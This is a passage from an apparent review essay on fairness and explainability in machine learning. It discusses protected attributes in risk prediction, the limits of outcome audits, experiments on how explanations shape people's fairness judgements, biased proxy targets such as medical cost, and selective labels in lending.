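*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) discusses an argument of this kind about prior arrests. If the police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, three prior arrests are weaker evidence of danger for a Black defendant than for a white one. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white defendants have three prior arrests, and 20% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white defendants would reoffend. A model that ignores race gives them all a risk of 30%, so a court that detains everyone above 25% detains both groups. A model that uses race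 gives the correct risks of 20% and 40%, so the court releases the Black defendants.

The first model overstates the risk of every Black defendant in the example, yet an auditor who looked only for a low weight on race would approve of it and object to the second. Nyarko and colleagues cite findings that tools that ignore gender also overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. They also mention car insurance, where prices depend partly on speeding tickets. If the police ticket some groups more readily, the tickets will exaggerate those drivers' risk of a collision.

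Deck and colleagues give two more examples. Students who can afford coaching and repeated attempts get higher scores on admissions tests, so the relationship between a score and later success at college can differ between groups. The language of hate speech varies with whom it targets, so a detector that has to ignore the target may learn mainly the patterns that fit the largest group.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a preference for fairness should change how one uses a prediction, not how one makes it. A college that wants a more equal intake should predict each applicant's success as accurately as possible, with race among the inputs if it helps, and then set different thresholds for different groups. In the paper's data on college admissions, including race could improve both equity and efficiency. The argument is strong as long as the prediction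 target is sound and the college adjusts the thresholds. If it used the more accurate predictions with a single threshold, its intake might become less equal than before.

Adding the protected attribute doesn't always favour the disadvantaged group. It helps Black defendants in the arrest example because the other inputs overstate their risk. In the Federal Reserve's credit data, Black borrowers repaid less well on average than others with the same score, so adding race to the credit-scoring model would probably have lowered their scores further.

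When people make the final decision, disparities depend on more than the predictions. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show that leaving group information out of a prediction may not reduce disparities in people's decisions, and may even increase them. In their laboratory experiment, predictions that used gender-specific information could reduce the average gender disparity in decisions.

Most people initially oppose models that use a protected attribute. In a survey of Americans in July 2020, Nyarko and colleagues asked whether tools that assess defendants before trial should take race or gender into account. Among participants given no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race, and 65% preferred one that ignored gender. Other participants first read a short passage on how ignoring the attribute could harm Black or female defendants, and their average preference was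 not clearly different from neutral. Computer scientists and practising lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

The passage gave only one side of the argument, and the groups were small (120 people read it and 126 received no information). Still, the shift suggests that many people object to the use of race because they expect it to hurt groups that are already worse off, and that they change their minds when they learn it might not.

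### The case for testing outcomes alone

If the protected attribute's weight is such a poor guide to outcomes, perhaps auditors should test the outcomes and leave explanations aside. Deck and colleagues cite Springer and Whittaker's *Making Transparency Clear* (2019) and Warner and Sloan's *Making Artificial Intelligence Transparent* (2021) for the view that fairness audits don't require explainable AI.

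An auditor who counts the lender's approvals finds the 50-point gap without knowing that the lender uses area. Redundant encoding can't hide the gap, because the count includes the effects of every proxy, even those nobody has thought of. The count doesn't depend on an explanation method, so the lender can't improve the result by picking a flattering one. The same count works whether a short rule, a neural network or a human loan officer makes the decisions.

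Warner and Sloan's own position is less extreme. They call a system transparent for a regulatory purpose if regulators have an explanation of its predictions that is adequate for that purpose. Under this definition, explainability in the computer scientist's sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency, but regulators still need to know why the system makes its predictions. Springer and Whittaker also call explainability important in their subtitle, "The Dual Importance of Explainability and Auditability".

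Outcome tests have practical limits too. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate the 86% and 39% from its own records. It also may not know which group each applicant belongs to. It could guess from other facts, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model that is fair to the guessed groups can still be unfair to the real ones.

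Suppose a city has four districts of equal size, where group 1 makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the residents. The auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their district, so the first two districts count as group 1 and the other two as group 2. If a lender approves everyone in the first and third districts and nobody else, the auditor finds an approval rate of 50% for each guessed group. The lender actually approves 65% of group 1 and 35% of group 2.

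A gap in outcomes doesn't show what to change in the model. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, note that American lenders have to investigate whether their models have disproportionately adverse effects on protected groups and, if so, look for alternative models. Working with the nonprofit FinRegLab, they tested open-source explanation tools and tools from seven companies on credit models built from real credit records. Some tools found information about the models' behaviour that was relevant to this task, though no tool was best at everything they tested. For the lender in the example, even a basic explanation would show that any alternative has to rely less on area.

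### Equal outcomes from unequal rules

A more basic objection is that equal outcomes can come from unequal rules. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate this in their survey with two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises the group 1 applicant more for debt and rewards the group 0 applicant more for income.

Scoring two applicants differently can do harm even if both get the loan, because the same scoring could reject one of them if their debts were higher. Suppose the model adds 1.2 points per thousand of income and subtracts 1 point per thousand of debt for people in group 0. For people in group 1, it adds 1 point per thousand of income and subtracts 2 per thousand of debt. It approves scores of 35 or more. With an income of 60,000 and debts of 10,000, the applicant from group 0 scores 62 and the one from group 1 scores 40, so both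 get the loan. If both owed 15,000, they would score 57 and 30, and only the applicant from group 0 would get it.

Suppose all of this year's applicants have incomes of at least 60,000 and debts of at most 10,000. The model approves them all, so tests of demographic parity and equalized odds show no difference between the groups. The inequality would appear only among applicants with higher debts or lower incomes. These tests cover the people in the sample, whereas a faithful explanation of the model's rule also covers people who haven't applied yet. An auditor could find the same fault by changing the group on invented applications, but would have to think of trying higher debts, which the explanation would suggest.

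A model can also ignore the protected attribute, produce equal outcomes and still treat people unfairly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied training methods that aim for equal outcomes without letting the model see anyone's group when it makes a decision. If other inputs partly reveal the group, these methods lead to discrimination within each group. Suppose most people in group 2 and few in group 1 use a certain phone network, which has nothing to do with repayment. The training could raise group 2's approval rate by giving points for using that network. Members of group 2 on other networks would get no benefit, while members of group 1 who used it would. An explanation showing that the model gives points for a phone network would give reviewers a reason to question it, even though the groups' approval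 rates would show no problem.

This objection conflicts with the argument about arrests. A model that counts prior arrests less heavily for Black defendants also applies different weights to different groups, which Popoola and Sheppard would call procedural bias if it did so solely because of race. To tell whether the different weights correct an error or create one, an auditor needs to know how well the input predicts the outcome in each group. If debt leads to default equally often in both groups, the loan model's double penalty does not correct an error. The explanation gives the weights, but only the repayment records could show whether the difference between them matches a real difference between the groups.

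### What happens to explanations when a model becomes fairer

If explanations were a good guide to outcome fairness, we would expect them to change when developers make a model's outcomes fairer. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much explanations change. They used three datasets, covering urinary tract infections in young children, serious bleeding in heart patients on blood thinners, and reoffending (the COMPAS data). They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, first normally and then with a constraint that pushed the error rates for Black and non-Black people closer together. They then ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value and calculated the rank correlation between the lists from before and after the constraint was added.

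The error gap in the table is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. The ranges cover the four kinds of model.

| | Infections | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 7 | 9 | 210 |
| Error gap before, in points | 29 to 54 | 31 to 40 | 0.2 to 8 |
| Error gap after, in points | 3 to 16 | 3 to 7 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Rank correlation, logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
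| Rank correlation, random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation, XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation, neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings changed most for the neural networks and least for logistic regression. Sometimes the rankings changed more for one group than for another. For the random forest on reoffending, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among the others. Anderson and Visweswaran worry that clinicians may hesitate to rely on a model whose explanations shift in this way.

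Their significance tests exaggerate the changes. They call two rankings significantly different when they can't rule out a correlation of zero at a strict threshold, and with only seven inputs, zero is hard to rule out even if the order hardly changes. The random forest on infections therefore counts as changed with a correlation of 0.93, while the neural network on bleeding counts as stable among non-Black patients with 0.76. The correlations themselves are more informative. The bleeding results also deserve less weight. Only 2.3% of patients bled, yet three of the four models identified at least 97% of them in advance with almost no false alarms, which is implausibly accurate.

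The neural network for infections detected 53% of cases before the constraint and 1.4% afterwards. Its error rates became more equal because it missed nearly every sick child in both groups. This would count as an improvement in an outcome test that measures only the gap between the groups.

The most telling result for an auditor comes from the reoffending data, where the constraint reduced logistic regression's error gap by at least 24 points but barely changed the ranking of its inputs. The rankings with and without the constraint had a correlation of 0.95, so an auditor who saw only those rankings would have had little chance of telling which model had the large gap.

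## How people move from an explanation to a fairness verdict

An explanation may show a reviewer that a model gives points for using a particular phone network, or deducts them for a short credit history, but the reviewer still has to decide whether that is fair. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually decide this by intuition, without acknowledging it. If so, the verdict depends on the reviewer as well as the explanation, which experiments on human judgement also suggest.

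### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Critics of machine learning often treat two complaints as one. One complaint is that a model is inscrutable, meaning its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. Selbst and Barocas use a modest test of understanding, whether a person can work out the model's prediction in their head. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows, and harder still if an input sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. The additive model of hospital readmissions fails the test because it has 4,000 terms, even though each one is readable.

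A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't think why those rules would hold. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagined marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Anyone could apply such a rule, but describing the model further wouldn't make the rule less strange, because the description is already complete.

Explanation methods address only inscrutability and don't make a model's learned relationships intuitive. Selbst and Barocas add that restricting models to causal relationships wouldn't make them intuitive either, because careful experiments can find causes as surprising as any correlation.

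### What intuition catches and what it misses

Intuition works well when a rule is plainly bad. Doctors who saw the asthma rule knew at once that something was wrong. In another case, researchers used LIME on a model that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it relied on snow in the background. People can see without training that snow isn't part of the animal, and they can easily guess that wolves appear in snowy photographs more often.

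People may move too easily from an explanation to a verdict. The story in this example would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that while writing about it, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

If the pneumonia model had linked skin cancer instead of asthma to lower risk, doctors would have had no ready explanation, whether the link was a real effect or an accident of the data. In a real case, one employment study found that workers who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser is a sign that someone makes active choices. This may be true, but people can produce a story like this for almost any correlation.

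People who judge a model's rules by intuition need a default for rules that seem strange. In the computer scientists' examples, a strange rule stays unless it is obviously wrong. Some legal scholars would reject it, at least when it disadvantages a protected group, unless the employer can explain why it makes sense. Neither default involves checking whether the rule is any good. Strange rules matter because much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns that people wouldn't have thought of.

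Familiar rules may be a greater danger to fairness than strange ones. A rule that counts prior arrests seems natural, so a reader may approve it without asking how evenly the police make arrests. Selbst and Barocas mention that intuition can endorse false findings that fit existing beliefs, but they spend more time on the strange cases.

### Documentation as a remedy

Their remedy is to ask developers why the rules are what they are. Developers would record the values and constraints behind a project, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output. The records could be public, or private until a regulator or court demands them.

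Some of the information people need to judge fairness, such as how a lender uses the predictions, can't appear in any description of the model. A lender might automatically refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%. A credit union with the same model might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in neglected neighbourhoods who would accept an inflated interest rate. Few people would judge these three lenders equally fair.

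The main test case in the article is an imaginary credit model that uses social media data. It predicts default reliably but puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, and some of them sue. When a lawyer asks what social media has to do with repayment, the engineer can only answer that "the data says so". She could say more if, for example, her team had good records showing that the racial gap in approvals was 18 percentage points when they trained the model without the social media data and 12 points when they trained it with the data. The smaller gap would be a reason to use the data even if nobody knows why it predicts repayment. An explanation of the finished model would leave this reason out, because the reason depends on a comparison with a model the lender decided not to use. In this example, a judge who rejected the social media data because it seemed strange would widen the gap.

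The remedy has limits. The engineer's records show why her team chose the input but not why it predicts repayment, so they give no assurance that the pattern will last. They also cover only the versions the team tried, and a third version they didn't try might have had a gap of 5 points. Developers who know that a court may read their records also have a reason to make them flattering. Documentation is more convincing when it reports results that an outsider can reproduce, such as the two gaps, than when it only describes good intentions.

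Documentation helps people judge a model, but someone must still decide whether the recorded reasons are good enough. If the team had rejected a fairer model because it cost more, the records would show that choice, but Selbst and Barocas concede that it is difficult to draw the line on cost. They also accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records.

### Whether reasons make a decision seem fair

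Experiments on explanations have measured at least three different outcomes: how fair a system seems to people, whether they notice an unfair rule, and whether their own decisions become fairer. An improvement in one is often mistaken for evidence of improvement in the others. The evidence is strongest that explanations affect how fair a system seems.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge three imaginary decisions by public authorities, about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants read only the decision, and others also read one of four kinds of reason. Half saw decisions signed by an official, and the other half saw fully automated ones. Participants rated both the decision and the treatment of the applicant from 1 to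 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average compared with no reason.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and what caused this outcome | +0.82 | +1.22 |

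People rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones when the decisions came without reasons, but only about 0.2 points lower when they came with a reason specific to the case.

Participants' higher ratings after specific reasons can be defended on the grounds that giving people reasons is part of treating them fairly. A mother who learns that her chosen daycare centres are full, for example, can check this. That defence does not cover the reference to "applicable regulations", which also raised ratings but contained no information about her case. When a human decided the university application, ratings were about as high with this reference as with a specific reason, and higher than with the general rule. Ratings of the outcome and of the treatment were also very closely correlated (0.88), so people hardly separated the two.

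Perceived fairness also depends on which inputs an explanation mentions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) trained two models to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a teacher. One model could use only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other only words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance". They picked 14 biographies on which the models agreed and divided 600 people into three groups. One group saw only the recommendations, another also saw the job-related words highlighted, and the third also saw the gendered words highlighted.

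On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the fairness of the model with job-related words 3.53 on average and that of the model with gendered words 2.54. Yet both models had made the same mistakes, labelling three of the four women professors as teachers and three of the four men teachers as professors. The ratings are reasonable as judgments of procedure, which most of the questions were about. They would be misleading as evidence about outcomes, because the first model's recommendations were no fairer.

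### Whether people notice an unfair rule

Explanations can help people notice unfairness, mainly when the explanations name the protected attribute. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues showed 160 American crowdworkers a simple model's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The model was trained on the COMPAS data and used race as an input. Half the crowdworkers saw predictions from this original model, and half saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. Each person judged six cases, including two in which changing the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

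Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

- the weight of each input in the model
- the share of people in each category, such as an age band, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of similar defendants

People rated predictions as less fair when they came from the original model, and much less fair when they depended on the defendant's race. The two explanation styles that concern a single case made the race-dependent predictions stand out more than the two general styles did. The clearest contrast was between the list of weights and the list of changes. The list of changes could show that a defendant would have had a different prediction if he had been white.

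This result needs qualifying because the researchers deliberately included many race-dependent cases, and explanations of single cases reveal a problem only to people who look at the cases it affects. The original model made only 23 race-dependent predictions and 992 that didn't depend on race, so someone who checked six at random would have had about a 13% chance of seeing even one race-dependent prediction.

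The verdict also depended on what people already believed about using race. About a third of the participants thought using race was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original model less fair than the adjusted one. Participants who objected to using race reacted strongly when an explanation mentioned it. The same faithful explanation led to different verdicts because readers brought different norms to it, which is close to what Selbst and Barocas would expect.

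People find it harder to notice bias when the model uses a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 Americans to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender, and the other used the applicant's college, which was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

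The chart made people more likely to call the model unfair when it included gender, but it had no clear effect when it included college. One participant who suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college still couldn't tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured men, and told some which colleges were associated with women. Those who learned both facts recognised the proxy bias, with or without the chart. So they had been missing a fact about the world, which a faithful description of the model doesn't contain.

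More information can also make a bad rule harder to see. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone will pass. They showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little else, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics along with charts of the candidate's grades and the real results of similar candidates. The information was all correct but didn't reveal the rule the model used.

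In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. That group also rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 in the other two. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ clearly, and nobody in any group worked out the whole rule. The study is small, and it doesn't test a relevant explanation, such as a single line stating that the model used only race and gender, which would presumably have alarmed most participants. But it does show that an accurate, detailed display can still reassure people about a model they should reject.

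### Whether decisions become fairer

The evidence here is much worse for explanations. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the explanation chart approved women at a lower rate relative to men, whether the model used gender or college. In the gender version, they were more aware of the model's unfairness but still followed its predictions more closely. Participants in every condition made fairer decisions than the model alone, but those who saw the chart corrected its unfairness less.

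Participants' comments suggest one reason. Without the chart, some people judged colleges by their own ideas of prestige, while with it, some accepted the model's weights. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". The chart showed them a negative weight, and they came up with a story to explain it, much as Selbst and Barocas feared.

Participants' measured accuracy also rose with the chart, but this is weak evidence that they made better decisions. The researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid on time less often, and they used that pattern when estimating who would repay. Someone who simply marked women down would therefore have seemed more accurate.

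Telling people about the model's bias helped to correct their decisions. In the college version, participants with the chart approved relatively more women after they learned that the model favoured men. Goyal and colleagues also found that people who had both the chart and the information about bias were more aware of unfairness than people who had neither, but the two groups' relative approval rates did not clearly differ. They cite an earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped receiving the model's advice.

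Irrelevant detail had a similar effect in the bar exam study. People who saw everything agreed with the discriminatory model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups.

Schoeffer and colleagues' results look more encouraging at first. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants who saw gendered words highlighted changed the model's answers 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. Without explanations, people mislabelled women professors as teachers about 19 points more often than men professors. The gap was 9.7 points with gendered words highlighted, but with job-related words highlighted it was wider than with no explanation.

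But the explanations hadn't made participants better at finding mistakes. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, differences small enough to be chance. The model alone was right about 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57%. Participants overrode the model more the less fair they thought it was, changing 52% of its answers at the lowest fairness rating and 31% at the highest, but they changed right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

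A participant can shrink the gaps between women and men in the 14 biographies without labelling them more accurately. Suppose the participant changes the model's label from teacher to professor for two women, one of whom really is a professor and the other a teacher. This fixes one mistake and makes another, so the participant is still right about 8 of the 14. The share of women professors labelled as teachers falls from three in four to two in four. The model labelled no men professors as teachers, so the gap falls from 75 points to 50. The gap for teachers labelled as professors also falls, from 75 points to 42.

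This participant has made the decisions fairer by the standard of equalized odds. That is enough if the explanation was meant to even out errors between men and women, which it did by highlighting words that prompted people to push against a stereotype the model's errors happened to follow. But it failed to help the particular women whom the model had misjudged, because the participants couldn't tell which women those were.

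## What the training data can hide from an accurate explanation

In the biography experiment, the researchers could tell which women the model had misjudged because they knew everyone's real occupation. Auditors rarely have the correct answers to compare with a model's predictions. Their main evidence about people is usually the same data that the developers used to train the model, and if that data is wrong, the model will tend to reproduce the mistake. An explanation can describe such a model perfectly without revealing the mistake, because it covers how predictions depend on inputs, not how people recorded the inputs or chose the target.

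Developers may choose a target that measures the wrong thing. They may know outcomes only for people already selected, or have little or poor data on some groups. Even entirely accurate records may describe people whom society has treated unequally.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest. They had access, rare for outside researchers, to its inputs, scores and target, and to the patients' later health records.

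The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th.

The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the team also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

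The score was, however, roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost for both Black and white patients. Among the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to care, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

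To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who automatically qualified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses that year, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the increase measures the disparity rather than predicting what a better algorithm would achieve.

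The team also trained three models with different targets. All three used the same training method and excluded race. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
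| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Among enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

A simplified case shows why an explanation would miss this fault. Suppose each unit of medical need leads to 1,000 of spending in group 1 and 700 in group 2, and the hospital gives a place to everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8,000. If the predictions are perfect, a patient in group 1 qualifies with 8 units of need, but a patient in group 2 must have about 11.4 (8,000 divided by 700). A patient with 10 units of need gets a place if they are in group 1, where their predicted cost is 10,000, but not if they are in group 2, where it is 7,000.

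The complete rule is that people qualify if they will cost at least 8,000. It applies to everyone and doesn't mention group. A feature attribution for the patient in group 2 might show that low past spending reduced the score, which is true, but a reader could easily mistake that low spending for a sign of good health. To find the fault, a reader has to know that the target is cost, suspect that the two groups' costs differ at the same level of need, and get data on need. Inspecting the model helps only with the first, which a reader could learn just as well from a line of documentation.

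More accurate predictions of cost can widen the gap between the groups. Suppose the two groups are equally large and equally ill, and the model's only input is need. Its predictions can't reflect the cost difference between the groups, so it predicts 850 per unit of need for everyone, and patients in both groups qualify at 9.4 units. If the developers add group membership, or past costs that reveal it, the predictions become more accurate, but one group now qualifies at 8 units and the other at 11.4. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues' advice to predict as accurately as possible therefore depends on choosing an appropriate target.

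### Testing a measurement

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from algorithms are failures of measurement. The simplest way to describe a record that stands in for a construct, such as medical need, is

recorded value = true value + error

More data will cancel out errors that average to zero, but not errors that differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a precise estimate of the difference in height between men and women, but the estimate would be too large.

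Social scientists have developed tests for this kind of problem, and Jacobs and Wallach apply several to the health algorithm. One test is whether a measure predicts other things that the construct should predict. The cost score failed this test because Black and white patients with equal scores were not equally healthy. Another test is whether the measure has unexpected correlations. Jacobs and Wallach think the low share of Black patients among those selected, about 18%, should have raised suspicion, given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average.

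The algorithm selected Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample, at a higher rate than white patients. An auditor who compared selection rates could easily have missed the problem, and might even have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Neither a list of the algorithm's inputs nor a test of demographic parity would have exposed the problem. The researchers found it only when they compared the scores with patients' health.

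Agreement between two measures can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that count arrests, but all of these tools would share a weakness, since some arrests are mistaken and many crimes never lead to an arrest.

### What the observed data can't settle

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, which contains the facts one would ideally use for a decision, from the observed space, which contains what people record. A college might want to admit students by ability or perseverance, but it has only test scores, school grades and questionnaires. Training and explanation both use only the observed space.

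Suppose applicants in group 1 average 60 on an admissions test and those in group 2 average 50. Then

gap in scores = gap in ability + gap in measurement error

The 10-point gap could come from a 10-point difference in ability, measured accurately by the test. It could also come from a test that understates group 2's ability by 10 points when the two groups are equally able, or from any mixture of the two. The college would have the same scores in each case. A model trained on them would learn the same relationships and have the same explanation, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases.

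Someone therefore has to bring in an assumption. Friedler and colleagues discuss two:

- "What you see is what you get" means that recorded differences between people are close to the real ones.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups are about the same in the construct space, so any large gap in the records is a distortion. People can also adopt this as a policy, for example because they don't want to hold applicants responsible for the quality of their local school.

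If applicants' records accurately reflect their ability, a college is fair when it treats applicants with similar records similarly, and equal admission rates across groups would treat equally able people differently. If the groups are equally able but the test is distorted, equal admission rates correct the distortion, while treating similar scores similarly passes it on. Friedler and colleagues therefore read Dwork and colleagues' condition, that similar people be treated similarly, as assuming accurate records, because the measured distance between two people has to reflect how different they really are.

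The two assumptions don't cover every possibility. If 4 points of the gap are real and 6 are error, a college that adopts either assumption will make mistakes. Friedler and colleagues accept that distorted records can exaggerate a real difference, but note that people who suspect distortion often assume equality anyway because they don't know the true values behind the records.

New evidence can narrow the range. If the test understates group 2's ability by 10 points, group 2 students who scored 50 should later do as well at college as group 1 students who scored 60. The college can check this, but its grades are also observations, and if its teachers mark group 2 too harshly, the test will look more accurate than it is. Researchers have also compared individual questions, and Friedler and colleagues cite findings that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently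 for Black students. Such comparisons can reveal questions that don't fit with the rest of a test, but not a disadvantage that affects every question equally.

Developers of fairness methods face the same limit. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes a way to trade off conflicting fairness criteria, but acknowledges that the available data usually can't fully establish whether the recorded outcomes match the construct they are meant to measure. The method doesn't correct systematic measurement errors.

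### Outcomes known only for people someone selected

A lender can only learn whether people repay if it lends to them, and a court can only learn whether defendants commit new crimes before trial if it releases them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair they are for all applicants.

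The missing part can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications to LendingClub, an American online lender, from 2012. LendingClub issued loans for 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 2% if none of these would have, and 89% if all of them would have. The true rate is surely somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from these records alone.

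Selection can also change what a model learns. Suppose 100 people with short credit histories and 100 with long ones apply for loans. Loan officers approve only 20 of those with short histories, because they know from facts missing from the records that these people are reliable, and 19 repay. They approve 90 of those with long histories, and 81 repay. A model trained on these records will learn that people with short histories are slightly more likely to repay (95% against 90%). But if only 46 of the 80 refused applicants with short histories would have repaid, the rate for everyone with a short history is 65%.

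A faithful explanation would show that a short history raises the predicted chance of repayment. An experienced lender might find this odd and investigate, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. But if the officers had been less selective, the model might have learned that short histories are only slightly riskier, which would look reasonable even though the true difference in risk would be much larger.

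Selective outcomes also undermine the outcome tests that might otherwise catch such faults. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model can look fair among accepted people without being fair overall. Equal opportunity, for example, compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. The lender in the earlier example approved 86% of these people in group 1 and 39% in group 2. An auditor who used only the approved loans would calculate 100% for both groups and find no gap, whatever the lending policy, because everyone in that data was approved.

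One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions carry over. If an auditor wants to compare the shares of two groups that would repay,

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refused, and e is how much the predictions overstate repayment among the refused. In the same example, the lender refused 20% of group 1 and 70% of group 2, and the true repayment rates were 84% and 69%. Suppose the predictions are 10 points too high for refused applicants in both groups. Because the lender refused more of group 2, this error adds 7 points to group 2's estimated rate but only 2 to group 1's, so the auditor finds a gap of 10 points instead of 15.

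Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that also encourages the lender to accept a wider range of people, to learn how they behave. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair and as profitable as an algorithm that had access to every true outcome. This is promising, but the outcomes were simulated, and no real lender had to bear the losses.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, think banks are highly unlikely to lend regularly to people who fail their risk assessment just to collect data. They also argue that approving applicants at random would often be the only way to determine whether a deployed system has equal error rates across groups. If a lender approves 400 randomly chosen applicants whom it would have refused, and 240 repay, it learns that about 60% of such applicants repay, give or take 5 percentage points.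 The other 160 default, which hurts them as well as the lender. The lender would need a similar trial for each group it wanted to compare.

Some researchers change the target instead. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) predicts who has a bank account, as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all. One reason is that the African data on defaults has poor coverage of protected attributes. Account ownership doesn't depend on a lender having selected the person, but it does depend on whether a bank branch is nearby, so a model could learn to mark down people in places that banks have neglected.

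### Groups that are few, missing or badly measured

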